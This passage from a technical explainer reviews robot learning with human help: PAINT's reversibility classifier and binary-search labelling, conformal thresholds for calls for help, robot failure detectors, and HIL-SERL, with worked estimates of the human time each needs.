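Labels arrive only at a reset, so the agent's most recent steps have none. For those steps, PAINT replaces $g(s')$ with the classifier's estimate $\hat g(s')$, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the current reward is 0 and carrying on from the next state is worth 5 after discounting. If the classifier outputs 0.9, the target is $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 10 = 3.5$. If it outputs 0.6, the target falls to −1, so the agent also learns to avoid states where it may be stuck, as well as those where it certainly is.

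When Xie and colleagues dropped this estimate and treated all unlabelled states as reversible in the mug task, success after a million steps was around 60 per cent, compared with almost 100 per cent for the full method. The number of requests was similar.

The classifier is a small network with a single layer of 128 units. It reads the exact positions and angles that the simulator supplies, so it never has to interpret a camera image. Training and calling take turns in a loop:

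1. The agent practises and learns as usual. In the mug and peg tasks it uses the forward and backward policies of MEDAL, switching between them every 300 steps.
2. The classifier rates each new state. If its output falls below 0.5, the agent stops pursuing the task.
3. The agent moves at random for a fixed number of steps, 300 in the mug and peg tasks, and then requests a reset.
4. The person labels everything since the previous reset, and the classifier trains on all labels collected so far.
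5. The person resets the scene.

The random movement in the third step gives the classifier more varied examples of irreversible states. Without it, the agent learned more slowly in a maze task. On a physical robot running at ten steps a second, 300 random movements would take half a minute and could cause damage. Random exploration loosened the screws of the four-legged robot described earlier. After a false alarm, the mug would still be on the table, and the arm could knock it off.

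### One boundary in each recording

If the robot can return to the start from a reversible state, it can also return from any earlier state that led there without help, by going through the later one. Every state before a reversible state is therefore reversible, and every state after an irreversible state is irreversible. A recording between two resets thus consists of a reversible stretch followed by an irreversible one, which may be empty, so finding the first irreversible state is enough to label every state in the recording.

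PAINT finds that state by binary search. The program asks the person whether the robot could still recover from the state in the middle of the recording. If so, the first half is reversible and the search continues in the second half. If not, the second half is irreversible and the search continues in the first.

Take a recording of 25,000 states, or about 42 minutes at ten steps a second, in which the mug falls at state 24,690.

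| Question | State shown | Answer | States still unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 | Reversible | 12,500 |
| 2 | 18,750 | Reversible | 6,250 |
| 3 | 21,875 | Reversible | 3,125 |
| 4 | 23,438 | Reversible | 1,562 |
| 5 | 24,219 | Reversible | 781 |
| 6 | 24,610 | Reversible | 390 |
| 7 | 24,805 | Irreversible | 194 |
| 8 to 15 | Between 24,611 and 24,804 | Mixed | 0 |

Fifteen questions are enough because $2^{15}$ is 32,768, which is more than 25,000. A recording twice as long needs only one more question. As the agent improves, the recordings become longer and fewer, so the labelling work declines.

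A false alarm takes about as many questions as a real accident, because the published procedure always starts with the middle state and works toward the last. Asking about the last state first would identify a false alarm with one answer.

The argument for a single boundary fails if anyone touches the scene between resets, for instance if a colleague picks up the mug. The search is also sensitive to mistakes. In the example, if the person wrongly calls state 12,500 irreversible, the program labels more than 12,000 good states as irreversible, and no later question corrects this.

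### Four simulated tasks

PAINT was tested in four simulated environments, and all results are averages over five runs.

| Task | What cannot be undone | Automatic resets | Help before training | Resets with PAINT | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Entering a trench | Every 500 steps | 10 demonstrations | On schedule | 3,260 |
| Tabletop (mug) | Dropping the mug outside a boundary | Every 200,000 steps | 100 demonstrations, 1,000 irreversible states | 80 | 1,021 |
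| Peg Insertion | Dropping the peg off the table | Every 100,000 steps | 24 demonstrations | 124 | 2,083 |
| Half-Cheetah (runner) | Flipping onto its back | None | None | About 750 | 8,748 |

The Maze tests labelling and avoidance, but not calling for help, because the resets come on a schedule. An agent that believes it is in a trench moves at random until the next reset. Two earlier methods for safe learning needed a label for each of the 200,000 states visited, while PAINT needed 3,260 labels, about eight for each of the 400 attempts. The earlier methods assume that a simulator will supply their labels, though. A person labelling by hand would probably scroll through each recording to the moment of the accident, which is a rough form of binary search.

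At the end of training, the classifier correctly rated the route to the goal as reversible, but it rated everywhere else as irreversible, including areas the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the agent away from irrelevant parts of the maze. In a task where calls for help go to a real person, the same error would cause a false alarm whenever the robot strayed from its usual route, and it would hinder the robot if someone moved the goal.

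The mug and peg tasks come from the EARL benchmark, but Xie and colleagues changed them to make accidents permanent. For the peg task, they narrowed the table and removed the raised edges that had kept the peg from rolling off. MEDAL, which had done well on the original mug task, made no meaningful progress on either changed task with its ten scheduled resets. PAINT used 80 resets for the mug and 124 for the peg, roughly one for every 25,000 steps, and requested them less often as training went on.

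Xie and colleagues report that some earlier algorithms needed up to 15 times as many interventions. One reason is that *Leave no Trace* requests a reset when its backward policy fails to return to the start, which often happens early in training even if the mug is still within reach. But the comparison used a strict version that requested a reset after one failed return of 300 steps. A less strict setting, which needed fewer resets in the original *Leave no Trace* experiments, might have narrowed the gap.

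The runner has to match a target speed that changes every 500 steps, and it gets no resets unless it asks. PAINT reached its final performance after about 750 resets, as many as a comparison agent that received a correct label at every step and asked for a reset as soon as it flipped over. This is good evidence that the classifier detected the flips well enough. But 750 resets in a run of three million steps means at least one request every 4,000 steps on average, or about every seven minutes at ten steps a second, so the person who responds can't do much else.

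### Changing the rule for calling

Xie and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in the three tasks where the agent makes calls. A high threshold such as 0.9 sometimes reduced performance, while 0.5 gave high success with few resets in all three. The simulator carries out every reset instantly and at no cost, so these tests can't show which threshold suits a person 90 minutes away. The right threshold depends on the cost of a call and the loss it prevents.

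The agent can also use its Q-values to decide when to call, since a state with no route to the goal should have a low value. In the mug task, Xie and colleagues had the agent request a reset whenever the average Q-value of ten actions from its policy fell below a threshold. After a million steps, this agent had made about half as many requests, but its final success rate was significantly lower. It also still needed labels, because it used the reversibility classifier for its unlabelled states. A low Q-value can mean that the mug is on the floor or that the agent hasn't learned what to do from that state.

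In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) use the spread of possible returns instead of the average to decide when the agent should call an expert. The agent calls when the variance of its expected return is high, and it learns to estimate this variance without an expert present. In simple navigation problems, it made good use of a limited number of calls. Variance is a natural signal before an accident, when the attempt could still succeed or fail, but it is less suitable afterwards. Once the mug is on the floor, every policy earns zero, so the variance is also zero, and an agent that had learned this perfectly would have no reason to call.

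### Fewer questions and wrong answers

A person only needs to answer questions when the classifier is uncertain. In one variant, tested in the Maze, the program asked the person for a label only when the classifier's output was close to 0.5 and otherwise used its prediction. Success rates were similar with fewer than 100 labels. In a second variant, the program trained several classifiers and asked only when they disagreed, which took around 750 labels.

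These are large savings, but they are easy to achieve in the Maze, where two coordinates describe each state and the trenches never move. The program also skips confident predictions, so nobody checks the ones that are wrong. If the classifier wrongly predicts with high confidence that the robot can still reach a mug lying on its side under a shelf, the program won't ask about it.

People also give wrong answers, so Xie and colleagues simulated two kinds of mistake in the Maze, each with a 20 per cent chance of occurring. In one test, states inside a trench could be called reversible, and in the other, states next to a trench could be called irreversible. To compensate, the program asked about groups of neighbouring states and took the majority answer. With groups of ten, the agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the first kind of error and 80 per cent with the second, and it did worse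 with smaller groups.

Asking about ten states requires ten times as many answers, or about 150 for a recording of 25,000 steps. The simulated errors were also easier to correct than real ones are likely to be. If each answer independently has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, six or more out of ten will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But at ten steps a second, ten neighbouring states cover one second of a robot's work, and a person who misjudges the first image will probably misjudge all ten for the same reason.

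A separate test added random disturbances to the agent's movements. PAINT coped until the disturbances were larger than the movements themselves.

### An error bound that permits total failure

PAINT's main theorem limits how much an imperfect classifier can cost. If the classifier's output is within $\delta$ of the truth in every state, the policy that the agent eventually learns falls short of the best one by at most

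$$\frac{2\delta\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because treating a state as irreversible replaces the entire future reward. The second appears because the same error can recur at every step. The factor of 2 appears because the error affects both the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent chose instead.

With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, no extra penalty and a classifier error of 0.01, the bound is

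$$\frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 1}{0.01^2} = 200.$$

The highest possible return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Even with an excellent classifier, the theorem allows the agent to lose twice that amount, so it guarantees nothing about performance. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the classifier would have to be within 0.0005 of the truth in every state, including states the robot has never visited. Training reduces the average error over visited states, and a low average is a much weaker requirement.

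In the Maze, the classifier was wrong about large reversible areas, so $\delta$ was above 0.5 and the bound above 10,000, but the agent still learned the task. The classifier's errors were in places that the best route doesn't pass through. The bound therefore explains little, and the evidence for PAINT is almost entirely experimental.

### What the agent knew in advance

The mug task began with 50 demonstrations of moving the mug to its goal, 50 of bringing it back, and 1,000 randomly generated examples of irreversible states. Those 1,000 examples serve the same purpose as labels, but the total of 1,021 labels doesn't include them and would roughly double if it did.

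Generating examples of irreversible states takes one line of code in a simulator. For a physical robot, somebody would have to put the mug in hundreds of places it must not go, or describe those places in advance. Anyone who can describe them could also write a script that checks for them, like the one that worked well in Wu and colleagues' simulated tests. A learned classifier is most useful where nobody can write that script. The peg and runner tasks are better evidence for that case because they started without such examples.

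The demonstrations seem to matter less. When Xie and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, PAINT's success rate changed little, while the methods that learned without labels tended to do much worse with fewer.

PAINT also assumes that the best policy stays among reversible states, since otherwise the scene would need a reset after every success. That is true of setting down a mug but not of welding, because the robot cannot separate two plates once they are joined. The modified reward function therefore replaces the reward for a finished weld with the lowest one available, so the agent would learn to avoid finishing the job.

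A third limitation is that PAINT does not call for help when a robot is stuck in a reversible state. An arm that keeps pressing against an obstacle can still move away, so PAINT correctly treats its state as reversible and makes no call, however long the arm stays there. Deng and colleagues make a similar criticism of recovery methods in general. They argue that a robot using methods based on reversibility cannot distinguish a state it can return from and a state that leads to success. If most human help goes to stalled robots, as they believe, even a perfect reversibility classifier would prevent only a minority of interventions.

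### When no call comes

Xie and colleagues point out that the classifier may mistake irreversible states that first appear late in training for reversible ones, which would significantly delay the next intervention. The design makes this error hard to correct, because the labels that would correct it arrive only at a reset, and the agent requests a reset only if the classifier detects the problem.

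In the mug and peg tasks, scheduled resets limit how long an undetected fall can last. At ten steps a second, the limit is 5.6 hours in the mug task and 2.8 hours in the peg task. The runner has no such limit. A physical robot would need something similar, such as a person who checks on it every few hours whether or not it has asked for help. Three million steps take 83 hours, so a visit every 2.8 hours would mean about 30 visits, far fewer than the 124 resets in the peg task.

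The published plots show success, requests and labels over time. They don't show how long the agents were stuck before calling for help or how many calls were false alarms, which someone would need to know before leaving a robot alone.

Two later methods try to recognise irreversible states without a person's labels. *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* (2023) detects irreversible changes and requests help as rarely as possible. When finding objects in simulated rooms, its agents succeeded more often than agents trained with regular resets and used 99.97 per cent fewer resets, or about one for every 3,300 the other agents used. Much of that reduction is probably due to the task, since an agent that only moves around a room has few ways to make an irreversible change.

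*Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* (Lee, 2025) addresses the problem of unfamiliar accidents more directly. Its algorithm, RSA, represents what the agent does in a state instead of the state itself. A mug behind the table and a mug under it are in different places, but in both cases the gripper keeps closing on air. A detector that relies on behaviour could in principle recognise the second accident after encountering only the first. RSA performed better than earlier algorithms and used fewer manual resets, in environments with and without irreversible states.

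### The hours a person would spend

No person took part in the PAINT experiments. The simulator answered the agent's questions and reset the scene immediately, so the saving in watching time is inferred from the design. According to Xie and colleagues, a person doesn't have to monitor the agent actively because it asks for help. This is plausible, and one can estimate how much work the person would still have to do.

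The peg task involved 124 resets and 2,083 labels in about 83 hours of practice. Suppose, as in the first worked example, that a person takes a minute and a half per call to come over and judge the situation, and half a minute to do the reset. Suppose also that each label takes five seconds.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Coming over and judging, 124 calls | 3.1 hours |
| Resetting the scene, 124 times | 1.0 hour |
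| Answering 2,083 questions | 2.9 hours |
| Total | 7.0 hours |

Watching the whole run would take 83 hours, so the design could save more than nine tenths of the person's time. Labelling would take nearly three times as long as the resets, although Xie and colleagues' measure of efficiency doesn't count it. Five seconds may be more time than needed for a peg that has obviously left the table and far too little for one wedged in a corner, where the person has to decide whether *any* sequence of movements could free it.

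The estimate also depends on someone always being available to help. Calls come about every 40 minutes on average, day and night, for three and a half days. Without a night shift, practice stops at the first call after everyone has gone home and doesn't resume until morning. Standing by to answer calls is also part of the monitoring burden, and a simulated experiment can't measure it.

### Calls for help on physical robots

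Xie and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work. Two studies from November 2026 explore robots that call for help, but neither trains a reversibility classifier while the robot learns its task.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, 20 people each supervised Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. A network trained on 134 recorded episodes in simulation decided when the robot should ask for help. Unlike PAINT, the network was trained to predict how much progress the robot would make after a person helped, as well as how much it would make alone. It asked for help an average of 10.7 times in a ten-minute session, compared with 17 for a simple rule that asked when the robot stopped moving or covered no new ground.

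Participants also rated their workload lower with the learned calls than with the simple rule or with no calls. This is direct evidence that well-timed requests make supervision easier, which the PAINT experiments could not provide. It does not show that people could leave the robot unattended, because participants had its map in front of them throughout, while also checking photographs of objects it had found, and a call came about once a minute.

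Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded how long the help took. They built a small arm that moved a cube into a tray and back out, using two policies that had finished learning. A program located the cube with a camera and called a person if the cube was outside both the tray and the marked part of the table. In three sessions with 31 minutes of robot time, the arm succeeded 37 times and needed five interventions, including those to set up the cube at the start of a session. The person spent an average of 2.3 seconds helping per success.

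In two further sessions, the arm also called for help after two failures in a row. Human time rose to 10.4 seconds per success, but most of this was spent on cubes the arm had knocked out of reach, including one repair that took 130 seconds. The extra calls accounted for only 0.8 seconds. They helped little, because a failed attempt didn't mean the arm was stuck. The arm placed the cube successfully in 8 of 13 attempts that directly followed a failure, and in 28 of 47 attempts overall.

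This is weak evidence from only five sessions, but it supports PAINT's choice to base calls for help on the state of the scene instead of on a count of failures. PAINT also avoids a lot of work by reading positions from a simulator. Even for one cube, Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their detector three times. Perspective made a cube in the tray appear to be outside it, a cube in mid-air could seem to be in the tray, and the arm blocked the camera's view at the moment of release.

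The log records the time a person spent helping but not the time spent standing by. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds, so the person probably stayed near the arm.

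## Experiments on failure detectors and calibrated requests for help

PAINT's classifier learns when to call for help while the robot is still learning its task. Many robots instead start work with an already trained policy, often produced by *imitation learning*, in which a network copies recorded demonstrations. Engineers can run such a policy many times beforehand and record which runs succeed. They can use these records to set the threshold for a call so that errors stay below a chosen rate, and to train a detector that monitors the policy for signs of failure.

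### A threshold from twenty past runs

Suppose a program gives the mug-carrying arm a *failure score* between 0 and 1 at every step, and the arm calls someone when the score gets too high. The score is not a probability, so the arm cannot simply compare it with $c/L$. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that derives a threshold from past cases. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe a simple version that needs only the highest score from each of $n$ successful runs. For a chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

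$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

Here are the highest scores from twenty successful runs, invented and sorted:

0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.61, 0.78

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 18.9 rounded up to 19, and the threshold is 0.61. If the next successful run resembles these twenty, its highest score is equally likely to take any of 21 places in the ranking. Two of those places are above 0.61, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 21.

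| Chosen rate | $k$ | Threshold | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 | 0.47 | 19% |
| 10% | 19 | 0.61 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.78 | 4.8% |
| 4% | 21 | None | 0 (the arm never calls) |

Twenty runs are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, because the threshold would have to be set at a twenty-first score, which doesn't exist. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the sets of twenty runs the engineers might have recorded. With the 10 per cent setting, there is about a 7 per cent chance that their set gives a true false-alarm rate above 20 per cent.

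The calculation works for any score, even a useless one. It uses no failed runs, so it doesn't limit missed calls. If five failed runs had highest scores of 0.35, 0.55, 0.70, 0.83 and 0.95, the arm would call for help in three of them at a threshold of 0.61 and in four at 0.47.

Scores also tend to drift during a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore sets the threshold at each step to the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin. Several of the detectors described below do the same.

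### Which bowl goes in the microwave

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use conformal prediction for robots that plan with a language model. In one of its examples, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model then gives its confidence in each.

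To calibrate the robot, a person labels the correct option in 400 example scenarios. The score for each scenario is one minus the model's confidence in the correct option, and the threshold is calculated from these scores as before. If the twenty numbers above were such scores, the threshold of 0.61 would mean keeping every option with a confidence of at least 0.39. A robot with a confidence of 0.50 in the plastic bowl and 0.42 in the metal one would keep both and ask a person to choose. If its confidence in the plastic bowl were 0.85, it would go ahead without asking.

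The options kept include the correct one in at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of new scenarios, where the user chooses $\epsilon$. If people always answer correctly, the robot picks the right step at least that often. Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold so that this guarantee holds with 99 per cent probability for the particular calibration set they collected. In tasks with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. The researchers therefore treat the whole task as one case and use the model's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step.

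The experiments, which included tests on physical robots, compared the method with a simpler rule that keeps adding options until their combined confidence passes a threshold. The threshold was tuned so that both methods planned equally well.

| Task and target | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food by preference (75%) | Conformal | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
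| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen errands (85%) | Conformal | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Across all the experiments, the method reduced requests for help by 10 to 24 per cent compared with the alternatives, a modest saving for the person. In the sorting task, the robot still asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials, compared with every trial under the simpler rule, so somebody would have to stay within reach in either case.

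The kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks although its plans met the 85 per cent target. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans, and sometimes it couldn't. A weaker language model, GPT-3.5, still planned correctly 87 per cent of the time, but it needed help in 86 per cent of tasks. Ren and colleagues counted requests but didn't time the answers. They do report that labelling the 400 scenarios in preparation took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

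### Detectors that watch the policy

A robot that chooses the right bowl can still drop it. To catch such failures while the robot works, a detector computes a score from the policy's actions or from the numbers inside its network.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a failure detector for policies that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, and when a policy is failing, they often disagree about the overlapping part. Sentinel adds up these disagreements and raises an alarm when the total is higher than in 95 per cent of successful runs. This check is fast, but in tests where most failures came from consistent but wrong plans, it detected only 44 per cent of failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check from video whether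 the robot is making progress. This second check took 14 seconds on average, and adding it raised the detection rate to 93 per cent. Since stalling probably accounts for more human help than accidents do, the slower check may be more useful to a supervisor.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successes, so nobody has to collect failures. Its best-performing score measures how unusual the robot's current observations are compared with those in successful demonstrations. But a robot can still succeed in an unusual scene. Agia and colleagues changed the size of a box that two robots had to close. The policy still succeeded 41 per cent of the time, but three detectors based on the similarity of observations raised an alarm in every successful run.

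*SAFE* (2025) introduced a failure detector for vision-language-action models. These models handle many tasks, so training a separate detector for each task would be impractical. SAFE uses the model's internal features, which look similar in many failures even when the tasks differ. It learns from successful and failed runs and treats every step of a failed run as a failure.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that SAFE's alarms come too early or too late because it labels the early steps of a failed run as failures, when the robot is often still behaving normally. FailureSpot's detector first learns from signs such as frozen or wildly changing actions. People then mark the moment of failure in the 15 per cent of training runs that are hardest for the detector to classify.

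Podolinsky and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach with a detector called VLA-TuG. They label the steps *before* the failure as failing and discard everything after it, because they want the detector to recognise what leads up to a failure. On new tasks in LIBERO-X, the larger of their two simulated benchmarks, VLA-TuG scored 39 to 47 on a scale of early detection where random alarms at the start of a run would score 20. SAFE scored 30 to 41 in its recurrent version, and FailureSpot 20 to 26. On the smaller benchmark, VLA-TuG scored 47 to 48, SAFE 35 to 51 and FailureSpot 36 to 45, and SAFE did better than VLA-TuG with one of the two robot policies. The comparison may be unfair to FailureSpot, which Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild from its description because it had no public code. The two studies also measure different abilities, one locating a failure exactly and the other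 predicting it.

| Detector | Learns from | Tests | Accuracy | Time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 10 to 50 successful runs per task | 3 simulated tasks, 1 physical | Pushing a chair: 10 of 10 failures, 1 false alarm in 10 successes | 9.6 seconds into the run on average (physical) |
| FAIL-Detect | Successful demonstrations and runs | 4 simulated tasks, 2 physical | Balanced accuracy of about 76% (simulated) and 74% (physical) | On average before a successful run would have ended |
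| SAFE | Successful and failed runs | 2 simulated benchmarks, 13 physical tasks | Physical: ranking score of 87 on familiar tasks, 64 on new ones | In simulation, often before the failure time a person marked |
| FailureSpot | Action patterns and some marked failure times | 10 simulated tasks | Ranking score for single moments on new tasks: 63 to 91 | On average before the marked time, at the best setting |
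| VLA-TuG | Successes and the steps before failures | 228 simulated tasks, 8 physical | New simulated tasks: 62% of failures caught in time, 37% false alarms | At or before the marked time, by definition |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, and guessing gives 50 per cent. FAIL-Detect's figures use whichever score did best in each test, so an engineer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. The *ranking score* is the chance, in per cent, that a failure receives a higher score than a success, and guessing again gives 50. SAFE's 64 on new physical tasks is therefore weak grounds for leaving a robot unsupervised. Sentinel's result on the chair is far better, but it comes from 20 runs of one task.

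### An alarm in time to save the mug

The *lead time* of an alarm is the time between the alarm and the failure. Suppose the mug falls six seconds into a run. An alarm two seconds later spares a person from watching and keeps the robot from practising over an empty table for hours, but the mug is already broken. A late alarm can reduce $T_{\text{watch}}$ and $T_{\text{idle}}$ in the cost of a training run, but only an early one can reduce the damage $D$.

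An alarm one second before a robot arm drops a mug gives the arm time to freeze with the mug in its grip, but not enough time for someone to walk over. In the physical tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, the average time to failure for each kind of failure was between two and eight seconds, so no detector could have given a person a minute's warning. For short tasks like these, an early alarm prevents damage only if the robot can stop safely by itself and wait.

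Many published alarm times don't show whether the alarm came soon enough to prevent the failure. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Xu and colleagues compare their alarm times with the length of a successful run, and in one of their examples the score jumps as the part slips from the gripper. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) measures the fraction of the episode that has passed at the first alarm. A detector can do well on these measures even if every alarm comes too late to prevent the failure.

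SAFE and FailureSpot compare alarms with failure times that people marked in recordings, but average lead times can also mislead. If one alarm comes ten seconds early and two come one second late, the average lead time is nearly three seconds, even though two of the three alarms come too late to prevent a failure. The share of failures caught in time, which Podolinsky and colleagues report, is therefore more informative.

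The marked failure times are also uncertain. If a robot froze or kept missing its grasp, SAFE's annotators waited for a few seconds or several attempts before marking a failure, so some "early" alarms may have come when the robot was already stuck. Podolinsky and colleagues took their failure times from an AI model that watched the videos. To test how much the timing matters, they moved every failure one or two seconds later. All methods then looked better, but their ranking stayed the same in the main simulated tests. On the physical robot, SAFE overtook VLA-TuG, which had led by less than a point.

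An alarm can also come too soon. With one policy, SAFE predicted 40 per cent of the failures after the first step, before the robot had done anything wrong. Such an early prediction could be a good reason to refuse the task, but a person who came at once might have to stand and watch a robot that was working normally, which the alarm was supposed to make unnecessary. *ReAP* (2026) aims to give warnings closer to the failure by estimating the risk of each proposed action before the robot carries it out.

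### When new runs stop resembling the old ones

Conformal prediction assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A new task or a rearranged table can violate this. When Podolinsky and colleagues set the simple threshold for 20 per cent false alarms, it produced 19 per cent on familiar tasks and 37 per cent on new ones. SAFE exceeded its target rate on three of five benchmarks when the tasks were new. Xu and colleagues tested their towel-folding robot on a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and gave their spill-cleaning robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Most of the detectors they tried did worse under these changes, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure.

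The policy stayed the same in all these tests. If it is still learning, every update can change its actions and internal features, and so the scores. Suppose an update raises all scores in the mug example by 0.2 without affecting the robot's success. Five of the twenty successful runs would exceed 0.61, and the false-alarm rate would be about 25 per cent. A drop of 0.2 would be worse, because the arm would call for help in only two of the five failed runs instead of three. None of the twenty successful runs would cause an alarm either, so a supervisor might easily mistake the reduction in calls for progress.

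Help also distorts the records. If a person steps in at every alarm, nobody finds out which of those runs would have succeeded, and the next calibration set contains only runs that stayed below the threshold. In the example, the run that scored 0.78 would drop out, and recalculating from the remaining nineteen would lower the threshold from 0.61 to 0.52. False alarms would then become more frequent although the robot had not changed. Where a failure does no harm, engineers could avoid this by letting some flagged runs continue.

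Xu and colleagues recalibrated for such shifts by calculating a separate threshold for each changed setting from successful runs in that setting. They also suggest adjusting the false-alarm level while the robot works, but they didn't test this. Podolinsky and colleagues leave adaptation during use to future work and note that their detector takes little computation, training in seven seconds and calibrating in about a thousandth of a second.

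Collecting the runs takes much longer. Their simulated calibration sets contained 158 to 209 labelled runs, which would take about three hours on a physical robot at a minute each. A policy that learns continuously would have changed again by then. Later sections describe signals designed for robots in training, such as ThriftyDAgger's novelty and risk gates and UniIntervene's detection of falling value estimates.

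Podolinsky and colleagues also use a stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which needs failed runs as well as successful ones. It accepts a threshold only if there is 90 per cent confidence that false alarms stay below one limit and timely detections stay above another. If no threshold passes, the engineers find out before they deploy the robot. With limits of 20 per cent for false alarms and 35 per cent for timely detections, a threshold passed in only 7 of 14 repetitions. In those seven, false alarms on new tasks averaged 15.5 per cent, but the detector caught only 37 per cent of failures in time. They did not try the method on the physical robot because it had too few successful runs, 12 to 14 per set.

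### How many calls would be false

All five detector studies measured accuracy, and none of them measured a person's time. To estimate the number of calls, one also has to know how often the robot fails. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

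With the limits of 20 and 35 per cent, Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 71 per cent of alarms are genuine. But more than half of the runs in their main simulated data were failures. For a robot that fails in one run out of twenty, the same limits guarantee only that at least 8 per cent of alarms are genuine.

Suppose such a robot makes 200 one-minute runs a day, and its detector catches 80 per cent of failures with 10 per cent false alarms. The robot fails ten times and calls for help 27 times, and 19 of those calls are false alarms. If a person needs a minute and a half to come over and judge the situation, as in the first worked example, answering the calls takes about 40 minutes, while watching every run would take 200. Even a detector whose alarms are mostly false could therefore save most of the person's time, provided that the two missed failures do little damage and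 that people keep responding after so many false alarms.

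## Physical robots trained with a person standing by

The failure detectors in the previous section monitor a fixed policy. When a physical robot is still learning, an operator usually stands beside it, watches every attempt, and takes over when something goes wrong. Since 2023, researchers have improved what the robot learns from these takeovers, and in 2026 several groups had software do most of the steering.

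### An operator with a three-dimensional mouse

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, presented HIL-SERL, which became the usual baseline for this kind of training. Each task goes through the same steps:

1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes some five minutes. A classifier trained on them then supplies the reward, 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.
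2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions, and then lets go.
4. Between attempts, a script or the operator resets the scene.

The agent learns *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its own policy would not have chosen. Demonstrations go into one replay buffer and the robot's own steps into another. Corrections go into both, and each buffer supplies half of every training batch. If, hypothetically, the demonstration buffer held 5,000 steps and the other held 45,000, the agent would sample each correction ten times as often as one of its own steps.

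A robot trained by imitation would treat the person's corrections as the right answers. HIL-SERL's agent estimates the value of those corrections from the reward, so it can also find actions that work better. Its policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, while imitation policies took 9.6 seconds.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 100% | 29% |
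| Picking up a USB cable and plugging it in | 2.5 | 100% | 26% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 100% | 41% |
| Threading a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 100% | 2% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 100% | 8% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 100% | 46% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials. In most tasks, the imitation policies learned from a comparable number of human corrections, so the difference lies mainly in how the two methods used them. The results were striking in 2024, although Luo and colleagues did not vary the scenes much or test the robots in unstructured surroundings. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still used HIL-SERL as a baseline on five new tasks.

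Corrections mattered most in tasks where the robot had to react to contact. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100 per cent for the pan. Nobody corrected the robot in the Jenga task, because stepping in during a whip stroke is impractical.

Takeovers can also harm learning. Luo and colleagues advise operators not to repeatedly steer the robot all the way to success, especially early in training, because the agent then overestimates its Q-values. A similar overestimation occurs when the replay buffer stores a rescue as an ordinary step.

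Luo and colleagues measured human effort as the share of steps in each episode under human control, averaged over the latest 20 episodes. This share fell to zero by the end of training, but the operator still had to attend every attempt. The training times in the table are therefore a better guide to the monitoring burden than the intervention rate. These times are short, so a method that removed the operator would save only an hour or two per task.

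### Treating a takeover as a penalty

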